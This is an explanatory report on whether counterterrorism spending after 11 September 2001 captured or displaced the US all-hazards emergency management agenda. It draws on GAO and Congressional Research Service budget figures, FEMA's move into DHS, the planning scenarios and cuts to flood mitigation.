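# Which threat captures an all-hazards agenda: salience, novelty and political sponsorship

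## What is an all-hazards agenda, and how can one threat capture it?

The all-hazards approach to emergency management means that a government prepares for every kind of emergency, including floods, chemical spills, epidemics and bombings, through shared plans, staff and equipment instead of a separate programme for each threat. It is the official doctrine of US emergency management, and an all-hazards agenda is a programme of work and spending that follows it. *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the doctrine. It describes the aim as preparing governments, businesses, charities and the public for "any large scale emergency event including terrorist attacks and natural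 or accidental disasters".

Emergency managers use "all-hazards" to mean either that a programme covers every type of hazard or that it funds the functions nearly any emergency calls for, such as warning, evacuation and medical care. A programme can meet the first definition without meeting the second, for example by naming every hazard in its charter but spending most of its money on bomb detectors.

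The case for sharing rests on those common functions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the lead federal agency for disasters, tells local planners in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) that a flood, a wildfire and a chemical release differ in speed and in the area they affect, yet each may force a town to evacuate people and open shelters. The town therefore covers those tasks once, in a base plan, and adds short annexes for whatever is specific to a tornado or a terrorist attack. The public administration scholar William Waugh wrote in *The "all-hazards" approach must be continued* (2004) that all-hazards planning means adaptable plans, not a perfect plan for every conceivable disaster. He thought adaptable plans far more efficient than a standalone programme for each disaster.

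### The four phases

Emergency managers traditionally divide their work into four phases. Mitigation reduces a disaster's damage ahead of time. The City of Irvine, California, gives building codes and levees as examples, and *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, a handout from Ohio's emergency agency, adds flood insurance. Preparedness covers plans, training, drills and stocks of food and water. Response protects life and property during the event and just after it, such as when firefighters tackle a wildfire. Recovery is the long work of restoring the community.

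TechTarget, a trade publisher, credits the names of the phases to a guide for state governors, the National Governors' Association's *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979). The doctrine was intended from the start to cover terrorism as well as natural disasters. The same project also produced a companion volume, the National Governors' Association's *Domestic Terrorism* (1979), which counted 106 acts of domestic terrorism in the United States in 1977.

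The phases overlap. A town recovering from a flood, for example, can mitigate by rebuilding on higher ground. Waugh complained that many people still read the phases as steps in a sequence. FEMA's training material now uses five areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery) and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training and exercising that supports them.

Different hazards require more of the same capabilities for response than for prevention. DHS listed 36 capabilities that police, fire, medical and other local services should have between them, and GAO found that 30 applied to all hazards. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, because attacks, unlike hurricanes, can sometimes be prevented. Of the 54 local departments that answered GAO's question about response, 37 said that responding to an attack had more similarities to responding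 to a disaster than differences. One expert told GAO that the Pentagon response on 11 September 2001 combined five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

The figure of 30 out of 36 is good evidence that equipment and training for attacks can serve in disasters, but weaker evidence that such spending covers what a flood-prone town needs. DHS derived its list from 15 imagined emergencies, 12 of them terrorist attacks, and sorted the results under prevention, protection, response and recovery, with no heading for mitigation. Some mitigation serves both purposes, such as GAO's example of shatterproof glass, which protects people in a storm and in a bombing. But raising a house on stilts protects it only from floods. If one threat does push another aside, flood-proofing and similar single-hazard work is the most vulnerable, because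 little of the money spent on the other threat will also pay for it.

### FEMA and the route of the money

President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging disaster offices from across the federal government. Before that, critics counted more than 100 federal departments and agencies involved in some aspect of disasters, according to FEMA's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010). A single town could likewise have separate emergency plans for its schools, utility, police and fire service, few of which referred to one another. FEMA also took over civil defence, the protection of civilians in war, from the Pentagon. Its first director, John Macy, saw that civil defence had much in common with preparing for natural hazards, and under him the agency built one system of direction, control and warning for everything from small local emergencies to war. Officials came to call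 this the dual-use approach.

FEMA has been part of DHS since 2003, though a bill before Congress, the FEMA Act of 2025, would take it out again. The all-hazards doctrine is now a legal duty under *6 USC 314* (OpenJurist), which requires FEMA's head to coordinate a "risk-based, all-hazards strategy that builds those common capabilities" the country needs for natural disasters and other emergencies.

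Local services do most of the work, and federal preparedness grants help pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the grants are distributed. Congress appropriates the money, and most of it is divided according to either a formula set in law or a DHS risk assessment. Each state names an agency that applies for the grants, receives them and passes money on to towns, tribes and non-profit organisations. A few recipients, such as port operators and the passenger railway Amtrak, deal directly with the federal government.

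A single grant fund suits all-hazards planning because no small town can afford separate command centres for floods and bombings, and because the same officials plan for both. In practice, DHS split about $1.7 billion among 12 preparedness grant programmes in fiscal year 2025. Among them, the Emergency Management Performance Grant ($319.55 million) supports general capacity, while the Urban Area Security Initiative ($553.5 million) goes to cities that DHS judges to be at high threat. The Obama administration twice asked Congress to merge such programmes into one grant, and Congress refused both times, partly because the plan lacked detail.

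Homeland security grants come with conditions. For the 2024 grants, FEMA (2024) required recipients to spend at least 30% on national priority areas, including at least 3% on election security. Congress, DHS and the state agency can therefore each direct the money towards a threat before it reaches a town, where officials may be worried about different dangers.

### Capture and displacement

Agenda capture happens when one threat comes to determine how a shared programme uses its money, staff and attention. The programme keeps its all-hazards name, and its plans may still mention every danger, but when officials consider a purchase or an exercise, they ask only about that threat.

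Capture can be justified, because a threat that accounts for most of the expected harm should probably get most of the money. Judging whether a threat does so requires estimates of how likely each danger is and how bad it would be. GAO noted in 2005 that DHS had chosen its 15 planning scenarios without regard to their probability. Waugh asserted that earthquakes in California and hurricanes on the Gulf Coast posed potentially far greater risks than terrorists did, but his short essay has no estimates either. The two sides were arguing over how to divide the money without an agreed measure of risk.

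Critics of capture are concerned about displacement, a loss to one hazard caused by another's gain. The displaced hazard can receive less money than before, a smaller share of the total, or less staff time and attention because people who used to work on it now work on another hazard.

A hypothetical budget shows how far a hazard's share of grant money can differ from its share of staff time. A county has two grants of $50,000, one for floods and one for terrorist attacks. Its emergency office has ten staff, each working 40 hours a week, and the county pays their wages from a separate fund. In the first year, five of them work on each hazard. The next year, the grant for attacks rises to $300,000 and the flood grant to $60,000. The larger grant brings more applications, purchases, exercises and reports, so the director moves two people from floods to attacks.

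| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for attacks | $50,000 | $300,000 | +500% |
| Grant for floods | $50,000 | $60,000 | +20% |
| Floods' share of the money | 50% | 17% | −33 points |
| Weekly staff hours on attacks | 200 | 280 | +40% |
| Weekly staff hours on floods | 200 | 120 | −40% |

The flood programme's budget has risen by a fifth to $60,000, but its share of the total, now $360,000, has fallen from 50% to 17%. Staff also have 80 fewer hours a week to inspect levees and run flood drills.

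The table leaves out facts that determine whether that last loss is real. If the grant for attacks can pay wages, the director can hire two more people and floods get their 200 hours back. Floods could also get as many useful hours as before if 80 of the 280 hours on attacks go to work that serves floods equally well, such as an evacuation drill that moves the same people along the same roads. Such overlap is plausible for response, given GAO's finding about common capabilities, but much less so for flood-proofing.

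The money column also doesn't show what the county would have received for floods without the wave of concern about attacks. It might have been $50,000 or $80,000. If it was $80,000, floods lost $20,000 to displacement in a year when their grant went up. It is just as easy to mistake a cut for displacement, since a flood grant might shrink for reasons unrelated to terrorism, such as a general round of cuts. Budget tables show gains and losses, but identifying displacement also requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

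### Two opposite worries

One worry is dilution, in which frequent or present harms absorb an agenda meant for a catastrophic threat. Floods happen every few years and voters remember them, whereas a nuclear attack may never come, so each year there is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Something like this happened to civil defence. FEMA's history of its own field records that the natural disasters of the 1960s and 1970s drew the nation's attention away from civil defence, and after the Cold War the agency moved resources from it to disaster relief, recovery and mitigation. That shift may have been sensible, since the danger of war with the Soviet Union had receded, but it shows that a catastrophic threat can lose priority within a shared programme.

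The opposite worry is that a catastrophic threat will draw resources away from more frequent hazards. In 2004 Waugh feared that the capacity to handle common disasters would shrink as money went to counterterrorism and people who did not know emergency management filled new offices, though he had not measured any loss. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published after Hurricane Katrina, reported that many local fire, police and health workers had told GAO that federal policy focused too much on terrorism and too little on hazards such as flooding, the most frequent natural disaster. Nearly three-quarters of DHS grant money for first responders that year went to programmes focused on terrorism. However, GAO did not choose its interviewees at random and warned that their views could not be generalised to other departments.

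The two worries cannot both be right about shares of the same budget over the same period, because one side's gain in share is the other's loss. Both can be wrong about the amount of money, since a growing budget can give everyone more. The same two worries have since appeared in AI policy, where some expect attention to present harms such as fraud and discrimination to dilute work on catastrophic risk, and others say that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms.

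Four causes could explain where money and attention go. The first is vividness: threats that people can easily picture draw more attention, and as early as 1979 the governors' report on terrorism noted that "symbolic" violence gets heavy press coverage. The second is novelty, which matters because a new threat has no programme or budget, so officials have to create them, while an old hazard already has an office that seems to be dealing with it. The third is sponsorship by a president, legislator, agency or organised group with the power and the wish to move resources. The fourth is spending rules, the conditions in laws and grant guidance that tie money to a named threat and can keep directing it there after public attention has moved on.

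## What did 11 September do to money and priorities in US emergency management?

The federal government spent little on local preparedness before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In fiscal year 2001, which ended that month, Congress gave about $233 million to the grant programmes for first responders (police, firefighters, medical crews and others who reach an emergency early) that GAO later tracked. In fiscal year 2005, it gave such programmes $3.3 billion.

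About $130 million of the smaller budget's $233 million already went to programmes for terrorist attacks. One of them, the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici programme, later became the basis of the Urban Area Security Initiative. Since officials had already built some of the channels for the new money, the novelty of the threat cannot fully explain what followed.

The sociologist Kathleen Tierney (2005), in *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies and Their Implications*, called the 11 September attacks the "ultimate focusing event". A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely seen event that pushes a problem up the policy agenda. Earlier US examples led to laws on single subjects, such as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, partly a response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Tierney judged that no other American disaster had changed laws and institutions as much.

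### FEMA's move into Homeland Security

The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 created DHS from all or part of 22 federal agencies, with about 180,000 employees. FEMA, which had been independent and whose director had nearly cabinet rank, became part of a directorate for emergency preparedness and response. Nicholson (2005), in *FEMAs Changing Priorities Since September 11, 2001*, pointed out that FEMA was tiny beside the law enforcement and intelligence agencies that dominated the department, and did neither kind of work.

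The Act told FEMA to keep its all-hazards focus, but Congress gave terrorism preparedness to a different office. The Bush administration had wanted FEMA in the same directorate as the Office for Domestic Preparedness, a Justice Department unit that gave states equipment grants, training and planning help for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The analyst Ben Canada (2003) reports in *Department of Homeland Security* that early bills in both chambers followed this request, but the versions that the House and Senate passed put the Office in the directorate for border and transport security. Critics objected that this separated it from the agencies that did similar work.

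*6 USC 238* gave the Office "the primary responsibility within the executive branch" for preparing the country for terrorism, including supervision of the federal grants for that purpose. It also transferred the terrorism work of FEMA's Office of National Preparedness to the Office. FEMA therefore kept the all-hazards duty, while another directorate ran the grants that were about to grow fastest.

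State and local officials had been promised a single point of contact, and this arrangement did not give them one. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, tried to fix that in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2005 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* (2006), he told Congress in January that he would merge the Office for Domestic Preparedness with the department's office for state and local coordination. In March he moved the Emergency Management Performance Grants, which support general planning by states, out of FEMA and into the merged office. FEMA had already lost the grants for fire departments and for Citizen Corps, a volunteer programme.

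Ridge's merger brought planning and firefighting grants under an office originally focused on terrorism. He could also have created a single point of contact by moving the terrorism grants to FEMA. DHS also asked the merged office, rather than FEMA, to write the national preparedness goal, which sets out what local services should be able to do. FEMA's directorate kept the job of building a common system for managing incidents.

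Tierney thought the change in offices also changed who counted as an emergency expert. The Office for Domestic Preparedness came from the Justice Department, and its guidelines gave priority to the police and other public safety agencies. She saw the same shift in some cities. In New York, Jerome Hauer, the former director of the mayor's emergency management office, complained publicly that Mayor Bloomberg was handing authority over emergencies to the police department, which Hauer considered weak at working with other agencies. Tierney's account of the transfers matches the statute. Her view that the transfers weakened local preparedness rests on the judgement of emergency managers, some of whom had run the offices that lost influence. She doesn't measure how well towns could respond before and after.

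### The directive of December 2003

President Bush issued two directives on emergencies in 2003. HSPD-5, issued in February, called for a single national system for managing incidents of every kind and a new national response plan. Critics wondered why a new plan was needed, because the country already had the Federal Response Plan, which Tierney thought had worked well in several major emergencies, including the 11 September attacks. HSPD-8, issued in December, dealt with preparedness and the grants.

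*Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-8* (2003), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, called for all-hazards preparedness, which it defined as readiness for "domestic terrorist attacks, major disasters, and other emergencies". It required the secretary of homeland security to draw up a national all-hazards goal with measurable targets that would "appropriately balance" the threat and size of attacks and disasters against the resources needed to deal with them. To keep receiving federal preparedness aid, states had to adopt all-hazards strategies by September 2005, as far as the law allowed.

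Bush then qualified the balance in five separate paragraphs:

- Local services should be ready for major events, "especially" for preventing and responding to threatened terrorist attacks.
- The system for assessing the country's readiness should cover major events, "especially" acts of terrorism.
- State strategies should address areas of higher risk, "especially to terrorism".
- Agencies should divide the aid among states according to population, critical infrastructure and other risk factors, "particularly terrorism threats".
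- The aid should build capacity for major events, "especially terrorism", and was not primarily meant to support normal local operations.

The last two mattered most for funding. A town could describe floods in its strategy, but the agencies dividing the aid had instructions to look at terrorism threats in particular. The exclusion of normal operations also worked against frequent hazards, because a hazard that recurs often enough tends to become part of a fire department's ordinary work.

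As Tierney observed, the directive does not mention mitigation. Its definition of prevention covers only reducing the likelihood or consequences of terrorist attacks. An official could have cited it to justify a shared command centre, but would have found little support in it for buying out houses on a flood plain. The emphasis changed under the next president, Barack Obama, whose directive of March 2011 names terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters together as the greatest risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*.

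### What GAO counted

The fullest account of the funding is a July 2005 GAO report requested by the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on emergency management. Between May 2004 and May 2005, GAO staff compared appropriations for the main grant programmes, read the statutes and DHS's plans, and interviewed federal officials and professional associations. They also used a structured set of questions to survey 69 first responder departments in 31 localities across ten states.

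GAO found that DHS agencies had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, primarily to deal with terrorist attacks. GAO's earlier testimony, *Homeland Security* (2005), reported about $10.5 billion for fiscal 2002 to 2005, but that figure covers only grants that the Office for Domestic Preparedness managed.

The yearly appropriations show when the direction changed. The percentages in the last column follow from GAO's amounts.

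| Fiscal year | Terrorism programmes | All-hazards programmes | Terrorism's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $130 million | $103 million | 56% |
| 2003 | $2,500 million | $918 million | 73% |
| 2004 | $2,925 million | $1,000 million | 75% |
| 2005 | $2,385 million | $960 million | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | $2,640 million | $720 million | 79% |

Combined funding for terrorism and all-hazards programmes rose from $233 million in 2001 to $941 million in 2002 and $3.4 billion in 2003. Between 2001 and 2005, terrorism funding grew about eighteenfold and all-hazards funding about ninefold. Most of the increase in terrorism funding came from the State Homeland Security Grant, which grew from about $109 million to about $1.1 billion, and the Urban Area Security Initiative, which grew from about $21 million under its predecessor to $885 million.

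The 2001 row is the least reliable. *Desert, Storm*, a History News Network extract from a Slate article, puts FEMA's main grants for state and local emergency management at $270 million around the time of the attacks. That is more than GAO's all-hazards total for the year, so the two sources must have counted different programmes. A higher starting point would shrink the ninefold growth considerably, and whether natural hazards lost money outright depends partly on which baseline is right.

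The fiscal 2005 figures are firmer. Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three terrorism programmes, the two above and the Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention Program, which got $400 million. It gave about $960 million to all-hazards programmes, but $715 million of that was for fire departments, to protect the public and firefighters from fire and related hazards. The Emergency Management Performance Grants, the programme closest to the doctrine of shared plans and staff, received $180 million, or about 5% of the combined total. Smaller programmes shared the remaining $65 million.

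The Congressional Research Service acknowledged that there was no agreed list of which programmes to count. Its table for fiscal 2005 shows $1.2 billion for the Urban Area Security Initiative, because it includes $315 million for the security of ports, railways, buses and lorries that GAO appears to have left out. Adding that money to GAO's figures raises terrorism's share from 71% to about 74%, so GAO's "almost 3 of every 4" dollars is a fair description under either method.

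The same table shows that the White House wanted to shift more of the money to terrorism programmes than Congress did. Under the president's budget for fiscal 2005, those programmes would have had 79% of the money. The administration requested $500 million for fire departments and $170 million for general emergency management, and Congress provided $715 million and $180 million. Congress limited the shift but did not reverse it, and the administration again requested $500 million for fire departments the following year.

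### How the law directed the money

Lawmakers had named terrorism in the statutes behind each of the three largest programmes, so DHS did not choose this direction alone. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set up the state grants to help states and towns prepare for and respond to acts of terrorism, including attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The appropriations acts that funded the Urban Area Security Initiative confined it to threats or acts of terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction in high-threat, high-density cities. The third programme has "terrorism prevention" in its title.

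By contrast, the statute for the Emergency Management Performance Grants refers to multi-hazard preparedness and mitigation. A state official could base an application mainly on floods under that law but not under the PATRIOT Act, whose grants had six times as much money. Even a federal official who thought floods were more dangerous than terrorism would have needed some connection to terrorism to approve a purchase with PATRIOT Act money.

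The same test applied to individual purchases. DHS kept a list of equipment that recipients could buy. Its officials told GAO that they had not drawn up the list with uses other than terrorism in mind, but that flexibility for dual use was reasonable and the rules had allowed it even before fiscal 2005. The list mattered because equipment made up 78% of planned spending under the state grants and 74% under the urban ones, roughly $2 billion in total. Planning, which all-hazards doctrine treats as the common core, took about 10% of the money in fiscal 2004.

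According to *Desert, Storm*, Don Greene, an emergency manager in Shelby County, Alabama, received $250,000 for chemical warfare suits but could not get money for an emergency operations centre that would have improved communications during tornadoes. "I really don't think Osama Bin Laden wants to attack Shelby County," he said. This is one case, and other counties may have fared better, since state and local officials told GAO that they had found uses beyond terrorism for most of what they received. But an operations centre is the kind of shared asset that all-hazards planning recommends, and it would have been useful in an attack too.

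Minimum shares for each state spread the terrorism money well beyond the likely targets. Section 1014 of the PATRIOT Act guaranteed every state, whatever its size, at least 0.75% of the funds, or $8.25 million of the $1.1 billion in state grants in fiscal 2005. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had the same guarantee, and four smaller territories were guaranteed 0.25% each, so 40% of the money was committed regardless of risk.

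The state minimum gave thinly populated states, where an attack was improbable, large grants whose statutory purpose was counterterrorism. The Congressional Research Service noted that many states also relied on these grants for natural hazards. The administration proposed a new formula based on population, critical infrastructure and terrorism risk, and Ridge explained that the money should go to the large cities terrorists were most likely to attack. That would have been a more sensible way to fight terrorism, but it would have taken money from places that were using some of it for storms and floods. Congress kept the minimum for fiscal 2005.

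To check how states used the grants, DHS staff visited 44 of the 56 recipient states and territories in fiscal 2004. The states GAO visited had their own controls to keep dual-use purchases within the guidelines. That year DHS also stopped asking for itemised spending lists and began asking managers to show how their spending served the goals of their state's homeland security strategy. This gave local officials more discretion, though the goals still had to fit the terrorism programmes.

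### The fifteen planning scenarios

The national preparedness goal shows the same preference in the choice of emergencies to plan for. President Bush's Homeland Security Council developed 15 scenarios as a basis for the goal. Twelve are attacks:

- four chemical attacks, with a blister agent, a toxic chemical, a nerve agent and an exploding chlorine tank;
- four biological attacks, with anthrax, plague, contaminated food and foot-and-mouth disease;
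- an improvised nuclear device, a radiological device, an ordinary bomb and a cyber attack.

The other three of the 15 emergencies are an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed every task that the 15 emergencies would require, removed duplicates, which left just over 1,600, and picked about 300 as critical. From these they derived the 36 capabilities that local services were expected to share. DHS published the result in its *Interim National Preparedness Goal* (2005), which mentions both terrorism and natural disasters in its opening lines.

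The scenarios left out floods, industrial accidents and transport accidents. According to DHS, the council excluded emergencies for which the country already had well-tested responses, or which would need only some of the capabilities covered by another scenario. Officials added that planners had long experience, insurance data and seasonal patterns to draw on for natural disasters, but nothing comparable for terrorism. They considered consequences rather than probabilities because the odds of an attack were so uncertain.

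This reasoning is better than the critics allowed. If the purpose is to find out which capabilities the country lacks, planners learn little from a flood that local crews have handled many times. DHS found that about 80% of the tasks were needed in every scenario, so a list made up mostly of attacks still produced skills useful in a hurricane.

A list drawn from unfamiliar threats works less well as a guide to spending, because it will tend to show gaps in the response to those threats, while towns that are familiar with floods may still lack levees or boats. Some state and local officials and outside experts told GAO that the scenarios were not based on any assessment of risk, and questioned how plausible they were and how many involved terrorism. DHS replied that it had never meant to rank the scenarios. But it also planned to use the resulting capabilities to decide which gaps to fund,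 and GAO could not see how DHS would set priorities among gaps without considering the probabilities it had left out. DHS did not expect to have a full system for balancing its investments before October 2008.

GAO did not judge whether the scenarios were appropriate, but it concluded that the response plan, the incident system and the preparedness goal all took an all-hazards approach, partly because they used general terms such as "incident management" and consistently mentioned natural and accidental disasters. Six of the seven national priorities that DHS published in April 2005 also applied to any hazard. By these tests, DHS's plans followed the all-hazards doctrine, although most of its grant money went to terrorism.

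### What local departments told GAO

GAO interviewed departments in populous states such as California and New York and in thinly populated ones such as North Dakota. Its staff looked for variety and visited large cities, suburbs, rural areas and two tribes with their own police and fire services. They did not draw a random sample, and they chose places partly by who was available to meet them.

GAO met 69 departments, and 39 of them answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants. Of those 39, 31 disagreed that these were focused on all hazards. Even if all 30 departments that gave no answer had been content, the critics would have been 45% of the whole group, so dissatisfaction was common among the departments GAO met.

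Other answers support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Of the 69 departments, 37 wanted more flexibility to use the grants for events more likely in their areas. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and four departments complained that DHS demanded too much emphasis on terrorism in requests for equipment and training. Sixty-one departments reported that their emergency plans covered the full range of hazards.

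Some evidence from the same interviews supports DHS. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the emergencies they were least prepared for and most worried about. A department that handles floods every spring may reasonably want federal help with something it has never seen. GAO had also reported earlier that state and local resources alone would probably not be enough for some attacks.

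The most common complaint was about funding over several years, not terrorism, and officials in 59 of the 69 departments named it as one of their main difficulties. One department was buying new equipment and feared that DHS would not pay to keep it running. This affects frequent hazards too, because a town that has to maintain specialised gear after the grant ends must pay for it from its own budget. GAO did not measure how often that happened. It also said that, without basic standards for first responders' performance, it was hard to tell what the grants had achieved.

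### The warnings before Katrina

Emergency managers and their allies had already objected. By May 2003, according to Canada's analysis, some observers feared that putting FEMA inside DHS would damage local preparation for natural disasters, while others thought the threat of terrorism had made the all-hazards approach obsolete. James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, told Congress in March 2004 that some of the reorganisation had weakened the country's ability to respond to all types of disaster. He argued that FEMA could not have been as responsive under him if layers of bureaucracy had stood between him and the White House.

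In 2005, Nicholson wrote that he expected the priority given to terrorism to leave Americans less ready for more frequent and destructive dangers. He noted that natural and accidental disasters had killed about 60,000 people worldwide in 2003. That total is weak evidence of the danger to Americans, because 41,000 of those deaths came from an earthquake in Bam, Iran, and American buildings and emergency services are very different from Iran's.

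In September 2003, thirty-five experts from intelligence, industry, the military and universities met to study "How Terrorists Might Exploit a Hurricane". They concluded that a hurricane was an imperfect tool for terrorists, but that small groups might use one to observe how security forces responded or to attack evacuation routes and shelters. The meeting shows that the new priority on terrorism could shape even how experts discussed hurricanes, though it is little evidence of how FEMA spent its time.

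The National Emergency Management Association, the professional body for state emergency managers, reported that the budgets of state emergency agencies were falling and that the cuts hurt poor states most, many of which were prone to disasters. In April 2005 its president, David Liebersbach, told a House committee that weighting preparedness so heavily towards terrorism could severely hamper the response to more likely events such as natural disasters. On 27 July he wrote to Senators Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman, who led the Senate's oversight of DHS, that FEMA's "long-standing mission of preparedness for all types of disasters" had been "forgotten".

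Liebersbach's members had an interest in the outcome, since their agencies depended on the grants that were losing ground. They were also best placed to notice unfilled posts and cancelled projects, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, shared some of their concerns. Brown had little experience of disasters when he arrived, but he defended the all-hazards principle inside the department and told his superiors, in muted terms, that he worried about the effect on FEMA's budget and staff.

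About three weeks after the letter, Liebersbach led a delegation to see Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, and his top deputies. They told him that DHS was weakening emergency management and that the consequences could be disastrous. Hurricane Katrina struck two weeks later.

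## Did terrorism money take from natural hazards, or only outgrow them?

The emergency managers who warned of trouble before Katrina believed that natural hazards were losing money. GAO found instead that funding for all the main first responder programmes rose substantially between 2001 and 2005, though more slowly for the all-hazards programmes. The historian Paul Kramer agreed with the managers in his Slate article *Desert, Storm*, writing that between the September 11 attacks and August 2004 FEMA's main funding for state and local emergency managers fell from $270 million to $180 million, and that mitigation funds fell by half.

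### The main state grant

Seven months after the attacks, Keith Bea of the Congressional Research Service broke FEMA's budget down by account in *Federal Emergency Management Agency Funding for Homeland Security and Other Activities* (2002). The $270 million in his tables is the Clinton administration's fiscal 2001 request for FEMA's whole emergency management and planning account. Congress voted $369 million, including $100 million for a new programme of grants to fire departments. That left $269 million for everything else, including training courses, planning, some mitigation and grants to states.

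The state grant, the Emergency Management Performance Grant, was one item in the account. FEMA allocated $133.1 million through it for fiscal 2002, according to Bea's state-by-state list. (His text gives a total of $116 million, which is close to the list's figure for non-terrorism work alone.) Congress provided $180 million for the same grant in fiscal 2005. Kramer seems to have compared a whole account with one of the grants inside it. The grant grew by about 35% in three years, well ahead of inflation, but its share of the money fell because the first responder programmes that GAO tracked more than tripled in total.

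Floods and storms could still have lost money if states had to spend a larger share of the grant on terrorism. FEMA classed 12% of the 2002 grant as terrorism money. The amount left for other hazards would have fallen below its 2002 level only if that share had passed 35% by 2005. This is possible, since Ridge had moved the grant into an office originally set up to deal with terrorism, but the share would have had to nearly triple.

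GAO's figures probably have the opposite flaw. GAO put the all-hazards programmes at $103 million in fiscal 2001, of which fire grants were $100 million, so its starting figure almost certainly leaves out the state grant, which FEMA had been distributing since fiscal 2000. If the state grant was about as large in 2001 as in 2002, the all-hazards programmes started at roughly $236 million and grew about fourfold by 2005, rather than ninefold. Most of the increase went to fire departments, whose grants rose by $615 million, while the state grant rose by about $47 million. Fire is a frequent hazard, so the firefighters' gain counts against the claim that terrorism deprived everyday emergencies of money, but it did much less for the offices that plan evacuations.

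If the terrorism and all-hazards programmes had been competing for a fixed budget, a cut to one should have helped the other. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2004 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* puts the state terrorism grants at $1.87 billion in fiscal 2003 and $1.7 billion in 2004, and GAO put them at about $1.1 billion in 2005. But Congress also cut the fire grants, which are all-hazards funding, from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration then requested only $500 million. This is a rough test, because Congress may have spent the savings on other security work, but it suggests that the two kinds of grant rose and fell together.

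Kramer also reported that $77.9 million had moved from FEMA's budget to other DHS programmes by mid-2005, and that officials found whole functions and budget lines had disappeared without warning. FEMA lost control of that money, but the total alone doesn't show whether natural hazards lost funding, because the new managers may have continued the same work.

### Mitigation

Kramer's claim about mitigation is better supported. The largest mitigation programme, the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, pays for work such as moving buildings off flood plains, fitting hurricane shutters and strengthening structures against earthquakes. A state qualifies when the president declares a major disaster there. The money comes from the disaster relief fund and is capped by law at a percentage of the federal aid for that disaster, so it rises and falls with disaster aid.

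Bea's figures, in millions of dollars, show how much the programme's funding varied before the attacks. The second column groups the money by the year of the disaster, and the third by the year FEMA committed it.

| Fiscal year | By year of disaster | By year of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 297 | 179 |
| 1997 | 224 | 702 |
| 1998 | 432 | 415 |
| 1999 | 214 | 671 |
| 2000 | 63 | 237 |
| 2001 | 130 | 221 |

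FEMA's commitments fell by two-thirds between fiscal years 1999 and 2001, and fiscal 2001 ended in the month of the attacks. The drop followed an unusually quiet period in which no hurricane made landfall in the United States. A comparison of two years of mitigation spending could therefore show a halving unrelated to terrorism.

Kramer more probably meant a change in the cap on mitigation funding. Congress lowered it for most states from 15% of disaster aid to 7.5% in the appropriations law for fiscal 2003. This was an absolute loss, because a state hit by the same storm could now claim half as much to reduce damage from the next one.

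It is harder to show that terrorism caused this. In its first budget, months before the attacks, the Bush administration asked Congress to cut the federal share of each mitigation project from 75% to 50%, and Congress refused. For fiscal 2003 the administration proposed ending the programme and spending $300 million a year on grants that states would compete for before any disaster struck. That was less than the $404 million a year FEMA had committed on average since 1996, but more than the average of $216 million a year since 1989 when the money is counted by year of disaster. Supporters and opponents both wanted to pay for mitigation but disagreed about how. Supporters could argue that every state would be able to apply, not only those that had just had a disaster. Opponents could reply that a separate appropriation would be exposed to budget fights, whereas Congress rarely challenged the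 disaster relief fund.

Competition left some vulnerable places without help. The Jackson Free Press reported that FEMA rejected three flood-mitigation requests from Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans. The rejections don't prove that terrorism money displaced flood money, since any competition has losers, but they show that places like Jefferson Parish bore the risk of the new system.

### The decline that began before the attacks

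The clearest cut to mitigation came before September 2001. Project Impact, a FEMA programme, gave communities grants to reduce disaster damage in partnership with local businesses. Congress set aside $25 million for it in each of fiscal 1999 and 2000. In early 2001 the new administration proposed to end it. According to Kramer, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake shook Washington state the next day, where Project Impact grants had strengthened schools, bridges and houses.

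Terrorism was not the stated reason for ending Project Impact. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), the public policy scholar Thomas Birkland recalls Michael Brown, then FEMA's general counsel, telling a 2001 conference on natural hazards that the administration saw little value in paying for what it considered frivolous community-building. Birkland admired Project Impact but conceded that this view was plausible at the time because there was little evidence that the programme worked.

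Birkland argues that the federal emphasis on terrorism significantly degraded the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, but also that FEMA's reputation and authority had begun to decay before the attacks. His evidence for the earlier decline includes criticism by Joseph Allbaugh, Bush's first FEMA director, of Davenport, Iowa, for not building a floodwall. The city had chosen to clear buildings from its flood plain and leave the land open, as FEMA had encouraged in the 1990s.

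Other critics date the decline later. Democracy Journal's *the gathering storm* puts its start in the third year of the Bush administration, when FEMA joined DHS. The date matters because terrorism can't explain losses that came before it gained priority. Birkland has the better evidence, but Allbaugh's record was mixed. In May 2001 he told a House subcommittee that FEMA did not do enough mitigation before disasters and that this work was becoming a higher priority for him.

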